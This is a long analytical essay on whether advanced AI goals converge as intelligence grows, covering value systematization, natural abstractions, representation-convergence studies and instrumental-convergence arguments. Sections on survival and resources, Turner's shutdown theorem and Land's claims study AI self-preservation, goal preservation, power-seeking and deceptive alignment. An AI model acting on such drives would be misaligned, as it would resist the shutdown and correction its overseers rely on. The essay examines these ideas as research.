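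Ngo replied to sunwillrise that some goals can't be carried over so neatly. Suppose someone believed that the earth was flat and wanted to reach its edge. Ngo argues that to represent this goal in a modern ontology, they would have to imagine a world with different physics, faked photographs from space and a vast government conspiracy. They would probably adapt the goal into something simpler instead, such as going into space, reaching the poles or advancing the frontiers of exploration. He expects many old goals to map to the same few simple concepts, so no one could recover the originals from the result.

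That could happen on a small scale. Someone who wanted to touch the dome of the sky might also settle for going into space, which would merge two goals. But Ngo's example has three possible replacement goals, and pursuing them would take a rocket, an icebreaker and perhaps a laboratory. He also overstates how complicated it is to keep the original goal. Someone would need a conspiracy theory to keep *believing* that the edge might exist, but the idea of a disc with an edge takes only a few words to describe. An AI would need that idea anyway to understand why some people once feared sailing too far.

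Ngo thinks the same pressure applies, less strongly, to goals that are merely messy. An agent might have wanted air when people considered it a basic substance, then learned that it is about 78 per cent nitrogen, 21 per cent oxygen and 0.93 per cent argon. It would then have to decide whether a gas still counts as air if the proportions are slightly different, or if the pressure is ten times as high. Answering every such question would make the goal complicated, so the agent might decide to want gas in general. Later it might find that "gas" is messy too, and change its goal again.

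If the agent counted molecules and could make any gas, it would make hydrogen, because a gram of hydrogen contains about 14 times as many molecules as a gram of air. Anyone who had valued air for breathing would regard this as a disaster, and the agent would have done it to save very little storage. It could instead set upper and lower limits for the three proportions, the pressure and the temperature. Storing those ten numbers to a precision of one part in a thousand would take about 10 bits each, or 100 bits in total, which is about as much as a dozen letters of text. The limits would be arbitrary, but the agent wouldn't have to decide every borderline case separately.

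A hundred bits could still matter a great deal earlier, while training is forming the goal. AIXI halves a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit in its description, so 100 extra bits make a hypothesis about 10³⁰ times less likely before any evidence comes in. If training chose goals in a similar way, and the training examples never distinguished between air and gas, the AI might well end up wanting gas. Nobody has shown that training neural networks penalises complicated goals so severely. But simplicity is much more likely to influence a goal during training than afterwards, when the agent already has the goal and needs very little memory to store it.

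### Whether smarter minds have simpler goals

Another commenter, rif a. sauros, pointed out that more intelligent creatures seem to want more complicated things. A dog has more complex goals than a single-celled paramecium, and a human has more complex goals than a dog. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand. Tao may well have a more compressed idea of calculus than other people, but he also has ideas that they lack, so his representations could be more complex in total. Similarly, sunwillrise reports that growing wiser has made their moral goals more intricate than in childhood.

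Comparing species doesn't quite test Ngo's claim, because dogs and paramecia differ in their evolved drives as well as in how well they model the world. A person growing up is a better test, though people also acquire new experiences and desires as they grow. Still, Ngo needs a reason to think that refining a world model removes complicated goals faster than it makes new ones possible, and he doesn't give one. A richer ontology allows short descriptions of goals that nobody could have formulated before, but, as sunwillrise notes, it also allows new goals with descriptions of every other length.

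*Value systematization* raises a further problem for the idea that the simplest goals concern tiny patterns. It argues that simplicity depends on the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world, and that even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales. Suppose an AI has a million concepts. Picking out one of them takes about 20 bits, whether it is "electron", "dog" or "power". The concept of a dog is built out of many others, but those don't make the goal more complex, because the AI already needs them to predict what dogs do. Ngo therefore suggested in 2023 that "maximizing intelligence" and "maximizing power" might be relatively simple goals for a superintelligence, and that "maximizing human flourishing" might not be far behind.

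In 2024, one of the critics made a similar point about image-recognition networks. Their later layers compress a picture into features such as "there is a dog", which describe large parts of the picture rather than tiny patches. Ngo replied that the representation of a dog should include the features that go into it, such as fur and a mouth. Counted that way, dogs are more complicated than squiggles. But his earlier way of counting seems more relevant to an AI that already has a detailed world model, and it removes most of the reason to expect goals about very small things.

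*Value systematization* also describes *value concretization*, in which simplification makes values narrower rather than broader. Suppose an AI has learned to value acquiring resources, and engineers then train it further in settings where the only resource is money. Valuing money would now earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler to represent, it might replace the broader one. Ngo thinks this could even work against deceptive alignment, because an AI that behaves well only as a means to some distant goal might become simpler by dropping that goal and wanting to behave well for its own sake.

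### Why an agent would make the trade

Bostrom argued in 2003 that agents will protect their goals, but he limited the argument to a superintelligence with an explicitly stated top goal, which is the design he recommended. Humans have many competing drives and may not have a top goal, and neural networks may be more like humans in this respect. Ngo's argument is therefore strongest for systems that Bostrom's doesn't cover, those with several vague values that haven't yet become one definite goal.

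A commenter on *Value systematization* doubted that even this system would simplify itself. If you value X, Y and Z, and discover that a simple principle W generates all of them, the commenter saw no reason for you to start caring about W itself. You could use W to save time, and check now and then that it still led to X, Y and Z. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob might find it efficient to improve the whole economy, but would still be doing it for Alice and Bob. Similarly, someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute could learn what the machine is for and still want the same thing. When humans do come to value the general principle, the commenter attributed this to *value drift*, in which people reason about the principle so often that they forget it was only a means.

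Ngo replied that the old values often aren't well defined until the person has the principle. Before Darwin, people could see that animals were well suited to their surroundings, but they mixed the idea up with theology, and the theory of natural selection changed what it meant. Similarly, a person with strict rules against lying and against causing harm has no settled way to choose between them when they conflict, and systematizing provides one. On this view, the person is making unclear values usable rather than giving up clear values for a simpler one.

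This seems right in some cases, and the conflict between the two rules is a good example. But a person can also resolve a conflict by following whichever rule seems stronger at the time, or by adding an exception that settles which rule applies in that kind of situation. Another commenter observed that chess experts' rules tend to become finer and gain more exceptions as the players improve. Their skill grows without their rules getting simpler, although they can test their exceptions against a fixed goal, winning. Ngo himself says that humans hardly ever systematize their tastes in food, and we don't expect greater intelligence to reduce those tastes to a single food.

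*Value systematization* treats the outcome as a tradeoff between simplicity and *conservatism*, the preservation of existing values. One could write it as a choice of the new goal *g*′ that minimises

K(*g*′, O₁) + λ · D(*g*, *g*′),

where D measures how far the new goal departs from the old one and λ is the weight the agent gives to conservatism. If λ is very large, the agent keeps its goal and only finds a shorter description for it. If λ is zero, the starting goal drops out of the formula, and all agents with the same ontology choose the same simplest goal. Strict convergence happens only at that end of the scale, and even there it leads to the empty goal of wanting nothing unless something else rules that out. In between, the result depends on where the agent began.

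Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people. Human brains have less capacity and less data than artificial networks, so people need simple principles more. Gradient descent also changes a network's values gradually, and developers will want systems whose behaviour doesn't shift suddenly. But neural networks have a known bias toward simple solutions, which developers are likely to strengthen because it helps networks generalise. Networks also sometimes show *grokking*, in which they stop improving on their training examples and then, much later, abruptly become good at new ones, apparently because they have replaced memorised answers with a general rule. Ngo's shortest summary of value systematization is "grokking values". But grokking concerns problems that have right answers, and it doesn't show that a network would exchange one final goal for another.

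By the end of his 2024 argument, Ngo thought that an AI's wish to preserve its goals was a compelling objection, because the objection doesn't weaken as the AI becomes more intelligent. He said it counts mainly against squiggles, and much less against other goals that people wouldn't want an AI to have. Nobody has established that pressure toward simplicity will make an agent replace its goal, rather than merely redescribe it, despite the agent's reasons to keep it. The premise about compression could be entirely correct even if agents don't replace their goals in this way.

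Even agents that gave conservatism very little weight might not want the same thing. *Value systematization* describes an AI that values curiosity and stockpiling resources and comes to want power over the world. Another values human morality and cooperation with other AIs, and comes to want the good of all agents. A third wants high reward and might come to want squiggles. Squiggle maximizers would not have converged on a single target either, since each could want a different shape. There are about a million possible descriptions exactly 20 bits long, and an AI that wanted only the shape described by one of them would not value the others.

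## The temperature of a gas: goals stated in natural abstractions

A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description would give the position and velocity of every one. But predicting how hard the air will push on a piston takes only a few numbers, such as its temperature and density. People measured temperature for more than two centuries before most physicists agreed that it had to do with moving molecules, and they kept measuring it afterwards. If an AI built in 1750 had wanted to keep a tank of gas at a steady temperature, the discovery of molecules would probably not have changed its goal.

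Temperature is a property of many particles together, not a tiny pattern like a squiggle. If many other concepts hold up as well as temperature does when an AI learns more physics, the AI could keep wanting ordinary, human-sized things. That would weaken one of the main arguments for convergence, that goals have to be defined in terms of fundamental physics to stay meaningful.

### What remains at a distance

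The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that many concepts are like this. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an AXRP podcast interview by Daniel Filan, he divides his *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions, or summaries of systems, on which many kinds of mind would converge. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions humans use. The third is that they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance, which is why different learners would arrive at them.

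The last part is meant to explain the other two. Wentworth's example is a table of billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the error in an estimate of where a ball is heading, so an initial error of a nanometre grows as large as the ball after about 26 collisions. A molecule in air collides several billion times a second, so at the same doubling rate its exact path becomes unpredictable within nanoseconds. The total energy of an isolated gas stays predictable, because collisions only pass energy between molecules.

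Wentworth's telephone theorem is a more general result for worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Over a long enough distance, noise destroys all information except what gets passed on almost perfectly at every step. The surviving information can be very compact. Wentworth's water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but he needs only about six numbers to describe its position and orientation, and a few more for the lid.

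He also concludes that an agent that wants to influence something far away will have to care about abstractions, because it can influence that thing only through the information that reaches it. This seems right about means but not about final goals. Suppose an AI wants one particular nitrogen molecule to be in the left half of a tank an hour from now. Adjusting the temperature won't help, so it would have to catch the molecule and hold it there. That is hard, but the difficulty gives the AI no reason to want a certain temperature instead. Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis already allows for goals that are hard to achieve.

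### Temperature before and after molecules

Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, follows the concept of temperature through two changes of theory. In the seventeenth century, temperature was the property that thermometers register, as distinct from how warm something feels. By the 1860s physicists had connected it with the average energy of molecules moving from place to place:

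⟨½*mv*²⟩ = (3/2)*k*T,

where *m* is a molecule's mass, *v* its speed and *k* a constant. Later they found a deeper definition,

T = dE/dS,

which is the energy needed, at constant volume, to raise a system's entropy by one unit. For a simple gas, the second formula implies the first.

For much of this time, scientists disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion. Norsen points out that they still agreed on the temperatures of things and how to measure them, and that without this agreement they would have had nothing to argue about. An AI told to hold a tank at 27 °C could have believed in the fluid, then in molecules with an average energy of 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, then in statistical entropy, without changing when it switched its heater on and off.

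Feyerabend thought the concept of temperature, like that of mass, did change. In classical physics, heat never flows by itself from a colder body to a hotter one, but statistical physics allows rare exceptions, so he regarded the old and new concepts as incommensurable. Norsen replies that nobody could describe these exceptions unless "colder" and "hotter" still meant what they used to. This is convincing for the thermostat, which would never detect an exception anyway.

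The new definition also applied to more things than the old one. Norsen quotes an 1892 dictionary that called the "temperature of space" meaningless, because only matter could have a temperature. Planck's work on radiation later showed that a region without matter can have one too. This wider scope could matter a great deal to an AI that wanted to produce the highest temperature possible, though it makes no difference to one looking after a tank. Some crystals contain atomic nuclei that act like small magnets, each with two possible energies. The entropy of these nuclei is greatest when half have the higher energy. At that point a little more energy doesn't change the entropy, so the temperature, dE/dS, is infinite. Physicists can bring nuclei to this state with radio waves.

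An AI that used the statistical definition could therefore reach an infinite temperature with one small crystal and be finished. An AI that used the average energy of moving molecules could never finish, and might turn a galaxy into furnaces. The two definitions agree about every tank of gas that an engineer in 1750 could have had in mind. The concept survived in the sense that Norsen cares about, but someone still has to choose between the definitions when a goal pushes it to extremes.

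### Two conditions and a theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept is certain to have a counterpart in another agent's model. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as the complete molecular states of two well-separated chunks of a gas. Each agent explains the connection between the two parts with a *latent*, a variable in its model that it doesn't observe directly. Alice's latent, Λᴬ, and Bob's, Λᴮ, may have nothing obvious in common.

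A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* if the two parts are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

Two distant chunks of a gas are related because they have the same temperature. Someone who already knows that temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by studying the other.

A latent satisfies *redundancy* if each part alone is enough to work it out, so that there are functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ with

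Λ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

Temperature also meets this condition, since a thermometer in either chunk gives the same reading. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies both conditions a *natural latent*.

Their main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

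The "if" part has a short proof. Suppose Bob knows the value of Λᴮ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent for him, and so are *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂). But both of these quantities equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if there is no uncertainty about its value. So Λᴮ determines Λᴬ. *Natural Latents: The Math*, a post about the same theorem, describes Bob's latent as a pipe between the two parts, which must carry anything that can be learned from both.

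The "only if" part holds because Bob could choose X₁ as his latent, which means remembering every molecule in the first chunk. This choice trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they carry the same information.

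For goals, this means that a utility function defined on a natural latent has a ready-made rebinding. If Λᴬ = *g*(Λᴮ), then

U(Λᴬ) = U(*g*(Λᴮ)),

and the agent can move from Alice's ontology to Bob's without any warp. De Blanc's procedure had to search for the map that did the least damage, and could find different ones depending on where it started. Here there is only one *g*, at least for the situations that both models consider possible.

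The guarantee applies only if Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions about the two parts, whereas better physics usually changes some predictions. So Wentworth and Lorell promise a scientist only that natural latents will carry over where the old theory predicted correctly. They also don't say how hard *g* is to compute. Averaging the energies of molecules is easy in principle, but some other function might take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Wentworth told AXRP that a system could even encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, and still behave optimally. He expects training to select for simpler and more robust arrangements, but the theorem doesn't cover training.

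### Two batches of coin flips

Few real concepts satisfy the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell show what happens to one that doesn't. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely at the start. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is heads if most of the flips were heads. Then she flips it another 1,000 times and notes the median of those flips.

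The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because the two batches have different majorities only about 1.8 per cent of the time. This happens when the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in *bits*, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin before it lands. Someone who has seen the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the first batch's majority.

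Let ε₁ be the error in mediation and ε₂ the error in redundancy. When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem states that the latent that satisfies mediation determines the other to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. Here that is

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

So anyone who knows the bias can predict the majority with very little uncertainty. The actual uncertainty is even lower, about 0.04 bits. The errors also shrink as the batches grow, with 0.058 falling to about 0.002 at a million flips per batch. The error is smaller still for a gas, because a cubic millimetre of air contains enough molecules to fix its temperature to within about five parts in a billion.

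The coin has no perfect natural latent, as the table shows.

| Candidate latent | Are the batches independent once it is known? | Can each batch reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | Yes | No, only roughly |
| The majority result | No, a batch with 900 heads still suggests about 900 in the other | Nearly always |
| Every flip in the first batch | Yes | No, the second batch doesn't |
| The bias rounded to the nearest tenth | Roughly | Usually, though the batches would disagree about one time in seven |

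Finer rounding explains more of the connection between the batches but makes the latent harder to recover from either one. Wentworth and Lorell's bound also gets worse as the world is divided into more parts, so they recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than 1,000 separate parts.

The error of 0.12 bits is an average over coins that turn up by chance, but an agent with a goal can choose its coins. Suppose an AI gets a point for every coin it makes that favours heads, and that a stronger bias takes more resources to produce. It will make coins that favour heads as slightly as possible. For these coins, the two batches give different answers nearly half the time, and the uncertainty is close to a full bit per coin. A concept that translates almost perfectly in ordinary cases can therefore translate badly in exactly the cases an optimiser produces.

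### Whether trained networks agree

The theorem doesn't show whether real learners use natural latents. Wentworth's favourite evidence that they do is how easily children learn words. A one-megabyte image contains about eight million bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images, and a rule for recognising apples could in principle treat each one separately. No child could learn such a rule from examples. Yet babies can learn a word from one or two examples, so they must already have a short list of things it might mean. This is good evidence that humans share concepts, but weak evidence about other minds, because humans also share a brain design.

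Artificial networks make a better test. In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that as networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations will converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested this by checking whether different networks place the same items close together.

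A common version of this test gives two networks the same items, say 1,000 pictures to one and their captions to the other. For each item, the researchers list the ten others that each network places nearest to it and count how many appear on both lists. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about one per cent. Huh and colleagues found that the representations became more alike as networks got better at their tasks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and says it extends even to human brains, but says there is no consensus about what the representations are converging to.

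Gröger and colleagues (2026) questioned the measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, comparing the scores with those that networks would get by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they found that a network's size can inflate its scores, and so can the way researchers combine results from different layers. When they corrected for this with a baseline made by shuffling the data, most of the apparent convergence with size disappeared on measures that compare the whole arrangement of items at once. Networks still agreed about which items were nearest neighbours, but the agreement about how far apart those neighbours were did not remain.

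That correction is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on dozens of vision and language models and thousands of training runs of simpler models. It shows that the correction can itself remove the trend if researchers apply it to the best score among many layers. The paper therefore treats whether the whole arrangement converges as an open question.

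*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) concludes that the similarity between language models comes from similar architectures and similar text, and isn't evidence of a common model of reality. It compares models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using a measure of overall similarity called centred kernel alignment. Trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random weights scored 0.864. The similarity between trained models was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

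The random models show that a high score on this measure is easy to get, but not that trained models are alike for the same reason. Two networks could be alike before training because neither distinguishes much, and alike afterwards because both have learned to tell dogs from cats. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which different networks converge on the structure that generates their observations. For networks trained on human text and photographs, that structure would include much about people and their belongings.

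These studies also provide little evidence about agents. An agent needs to predict what its actions will do, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that hardly anyone has tested whether models that make such predictions converge. Even the best-supported finding, that models agree about neighbours, is less reassuring for goals than it looks, because two AIs might agree about which ten objects most resemble a given paperclip but disagree about how much a molecular squiggle resembles it. An AI that makes as many paperclips as possible will have to judge objects like the squiggle.

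### Paperclips in a world full of paperclips

Neither of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions favours small or fundamental things. The speed of a gear is a natural abstraction inside its gearbox because you can infer it from any part of the gear, even though it may carry no information about anything outside the box. Natural abstractions can exist at any scale where many parts of the world share information, including the scale of office supplies.

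Someone who examined either of two large crates of paperclips from different countries would learn nearly the same things about paperclips in general, such as that they are usually steel wire, about three centimetres long and bent into loops. Once someone knows these features, a closer look at one crate reveals very little more about the other. The features therefore come close to being a natural latent over the two crates. Pieces of a single clip wouldn't work in place of the crates, because a straight millimetre of wire could just as well have come from a fence.

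If this is right, the natural abstraction hypothesis implies that goals about artifacts can survive improvements in an agent's world model. Even a superintelligence that knew the position of every atom in some paperclips could infer their general features and use those features to predict the rest. This counts against Taylor's expectation that paperclips will become more unnatural as agents become more intelligent.

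The protection depends on the world staying much as it is. If only one paperclip were left in an otherwise empty galaxy, knowing its shape would not help an agent predict anything elsewhere, so the agent would not need a general concept of paperclips. But the more paperclips a successful maximiser made, the more useful the concept would become for predicting what was in the next solar system. An AI that made teacups would do the same for the concept of teacups. Each AI would make its own target more natural, which is the reverse of what the convergence claim predicts.

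The hypothesis is less help in deciding which unusual objects count. Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which people once classed as fish. Wentworth answered that words refer to clusters of similar things, and that a cluster can have a well-defined average without a sharp edge. Whales are at the edge of the fish cluster and also belong to the mammal cluster. He thinks "fish" is still the more useful category for predicting the shape of a whale's body, while "mammal" is better for most of what interests biologists. Both categories are natural, so an AI that wanted as many fish as possible would need some other reason to include or exclude whales, as the diamond maximiser did with carbon-14.

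Ordinary paperclips have a typical shape, size, material and use, and these nearly always go together. A molecular squiggle has only the shape, so it is at best on the edge of the paperclip cluster. If the goal is to make things as close as possible to the average paperclip, the AI will make ordinary clips. If everything in the cluster counts equally, the AI will make whatever takes the fewest resources to make, just as the coin maker produced coins that barely favoured heads. The AI can use a natural abstraction to identify typical paperclips, but someone still has to give it the goal of making them.

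### Alien concepts

Yudkowsky has written that an advanced AI won't think in human concepts and will be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth reads this as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and explains what he would expect if Yudkowsky were right. An AI might want to keep humans around, but according to its own concept of a human. It would then replace people with something that fitted this concept and needed fewer resources, but that we wouldn't consider human. Wentworth would find a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable in that case. He thinks there is perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

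Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than the passage Wentworth had quoted. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones fairly well where they only serve to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find an AI with distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects a worse match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the worst match for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that never experiences effort might have no category for things that are easy to understand. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky thinks human values are heavily reflective.

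On this view, a thermostat's goal of 27 °C is about as safe as a goal can be, while "a comfortable temperature" is less safe because comfort depends on human bodies and feelings. Of the different readings of "paperclip", shape would carry over best, the capacity to hold paper less well, and what the makers had in mind perhaps worst of all.

One commenter answered that predictions about anything closely connected with people also depend on what goes on inside them. To predict people efficiently, an AI should therefore represent their values, even if it shares none of them. This seems right as long as there are people to predict. The AI doesn't need to feel cold to learn that humans turn up the heating at 15 °C. It may well be harder to learn what people would want in situations nobody has been in, since there is no behaviour to predict.

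Other critics question the hypothesis itself. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner separate the claim that many minds learn similar abstractions from the claim that Wentworth's mathematics correctly describes them. Either could be true without the other. They also criticise the research programme's progress and its relevance to alignment. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the first claim, that a wide variety of systems will converge. It is unclear how wide that variety is meant to be, and Wentworth conceded to Filan that his mathematics didn't yet address which agents it covers. He also admitted that it can't handle mathematical concepts such as groups, although these seem as natural as any.

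### Having a concept and wanting the thing

Yudkowsky suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at a goal of the builder's choosing, even if the AI has a suitable concept. He doubts that it can, and Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect current training methods to do this either. Both accept that an AI can have a concept without wanting what it describes, though they disagree about which concepts an AI will have.

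The function *g* that translates one agent's latent into another's depends only on the two models, so it carries over every goal about the latent equally well. If a thermostat can distinguish ten temperatures, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to rank them from best to worst, and every ranking can still be stated in a model that includes molecules. One AI might want the tank as hot as possible and another as cold as possible. They would understand each other's goals perfectly but still conflict over how to set the heater.

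Human values are also stated in natural abstractions. Wentworth notes that people care about trees and windows, not the fluctuations of quantum fields, so a theory of abstraction would greatly narrow the search for what people value. An AI whose goals were stated in natural abstractions would care about many of the same things, but it might want different outcomes, such as removing trees that people want to keep. The commenter who expects AIs to represent human values sees little reason for an AI's own values to be related to them by default. Another commenter compares an AI that represents human values without sharing them to an actor who can play a serial killer convincingly without feeling any urge to kill.

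The hypothesis does allow modest convergence while training is forming a goal. Suppose engineers reward one AI for keeping a column of mercury at a mark, another for keeping a sealed flask of gas at a fixed pressure, and a third for keeping a block of wax just soft enough to mould. If learners favour natural abstractions, each of the three might end up with a particular temperature as its goal. But a fourth AI, rewarded for keeping a tank half full, would end up with a particular volume of water as its goal, because the rewards determine which abstraction each AI learns to pursue.

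## Survival and resources: whether means become final goals

An AI that wants a tank of gas to be at 27 °C and one that wants as many teacups as possible have very different goals, but neither will achieve its goal if someone switches it off. Both could also use electricity, spare parts and a better understanding of their surroundings. They can pursue these things as means to their goals, without being given them as aims or valuing them for their own sake. Some believers in convergence think these means would replace any original goal, so that a sufficiently intelligent AI would stop caring about teacups or temperatures and want only survival, resources and more intelligence.

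### Why different goals need the same means

Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that certain aims help with nearly any final goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. An AI that wants to make teacups would make fewer if it started to want saucers, so it has a reason to keep its goal. Better thinking and technology would help it make teacups more cheaply. An AI that only calculates digits of pi could use any number of computers, because the digits never end.

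Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, puts part of this into mathematics. He describes an agent's situation by the lotteries it can choose between, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. In the simplest of his definitions, one situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. He proves that if the agent's utility function is picked at random, without favouring any outcome, the agent is more likely to choose the situation with more power. Survival roughly fits this definition, since a living agent can still choose to do nothing, which is a dead agent's only option. Free information also fits, because the agent can ignore it.

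Tarsney's proof excludes agents that value all outcomes equally. Every lottery is worth the same to them, so extra options add nothing. Power is useful as a means only to an agent that already prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney also assumes that his agents are certain their goals won't change, so his theorem can't show that means become final goals.

Even as means, these aims don't always lead to the same choice. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can press one of two buttons. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and dreads the fourth should press the first button, which guarantees an outcome it likes, while the second gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that likes only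 one outcome should press the second, which raises its chances from 1/3 to 1/2. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. He thinks this matters less if an AI has a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which would suit nearly any goal.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an aim can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He also criticises a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about how many ways of assigning rewards would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a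 room and stay in one of two places. If it cares only about where it ends up, and we rank the three outcomes at random, its favourite will be in the room two times out of three.

Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If there are ten of these, the agent's favourite state will be in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. Either we can make such agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what a real agent will want. Thorstad leans towards the second answer, which seems right. He also reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that an AI that wanted to keep its options open might have a reason *not* to disempower people, since doing so would leave it with fewer agents to interact with.

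### Land's claim that nothing else is real

Thorstad doubts we can predict that AIs will seek dangerous amounts of power even as a means. Land makes a much stronger claim than the one Thorstad doubts. In "Against Orthogonality", which Pollack quotes, Land starts from a point his opponents accept, that almost any goal requires self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity. He then claims that these drives are the only real purposes. As evidence, he says that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating a means. Elsewhere he calls the improvement of intelligence the greatest of the drives.

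Pollack finds the claim about nature plausible. Love, loyalty and a sense of justice may have spread because they helped our ancestors reproduce, though people now value them for their own sake. But this supports only half of what Land needs to show. Evolution may show that means can become ends, but it also shows that they can become many different ends, some of which conflict with survival, as when people die for love or justice.

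Machines can also come to value a means for its own sake. Thorstad describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and the agent came to value collecting keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The mistake came from training in which keys and rewards went together, and didn't require a better understanding of physics. Keys are a means to one particular goal, not to almost any goal, so agents trained on other tasks would presumably come to value other things.

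An agent that understood its own situation would have a reason to prevent its means from becoming final goals. An AI that wants steel only for making teacups should stop stockpiling it once using it would produce more teacups, but if the AI came to want steel for its own sake, it might never stop. It would therefore strongly want to avoid that change.

Keeping one's goals is also on the list of convergent aims, though it is not among the drives in Land's passage. If every aim on the list became a final goal, an AI that wanted teacups would also have the final goal of continuing to want them.

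People who argue that an intelligent agent would keep its goals often imagine Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee that he would then kill them. Land replies with a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee without taking it. Land thinks anyone who refuses this second pill is trusting something other than intelligence to decide what to do, and can't use thought to defend that choice.

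But Gandhi can think about the pill perfectly well before taking it. Suppose it would let him prevent ten times as much violence as he does now if he kept his values, and would lead him to cause that much violence if he lost them. If *r* is the probability that he keeps them, he should take the pill when

10*r* − 10(1 − *r*) > 1,

which means when *r* is more than 0.55. So goal-keeping isn't absolute, and an AI might reasonably risk its goals to become more intelligent. But Gandhi is using his present aversion to violence to decide. Nothing in the calculation gives him a reason to want intelligence for its own sake.

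### Whether a rigid mind can do science

Human Iterations offers a more detailed account of how an AI might lose its original goal. The argument has five steps:

1. To take over the world quickly, an AI would have to do pioneering science, such as solving protein folding or modelling human minds.
2. Radical science causes ontological crises.
3. Humans survive these crises because they don't have one fixed utility function. Different parts of the mind, in different moods, try different responses to the new worldview. The successful responses then merge, and the person's values shift a little.
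4. If this is the only way to survive an ontological crisis, any mind that can do radical science must be open to value drift.
5. Drifting values can fall into any attractors that exist, one candidate being Wissner-Gross and Freer's drive to keep as many options open as possible.

A paperclip maximiser that kept paperclips as its final goal would therefore be too bad at science to be very dangerous, and people could notice and destroy it in time. A dangerous one would have abandoned that goal before it took over. The essay admits that the new goal could be just as bad for us.

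The fourth step needs the most support, and the essay introduces it with an "if". Human psychology shows one way to get through an ontological crisis, but there may be others. An AI could store its original utility function and translate it directly into each new model, for example with de Blanc's method. Or it could leave the science to a separate program and use only the program's predictions. That would be risky if the program had aims of its own, but a careful AI could test it first.

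Later results have also weakened the protein folding example. By 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structures of most proteins very accurately, without anything like a crisis over its values. Modelling human minds or discovering new physics might still cause one. Even then, the fifth step requires an attractor, and drift doesn't create one. Without an attractor, a thousand drifting AIs would probably end up further apart than they began.

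### Oblique, not diagonal

Taylor's obliqueness thesis, from 2024, is partly a response to Land, who describes the relation between intelligence and goals as diagonal. Taylor couldn't find an exact statement of this view, so wrote one, the *diagonality thesis*: "Final goals tend to converge to a point as intelligence increases." Taylor rejects both this and the strong orthogonality thesis. The *obliqueness thesis* is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same, and that greater intelligence changes values without making them all the same.

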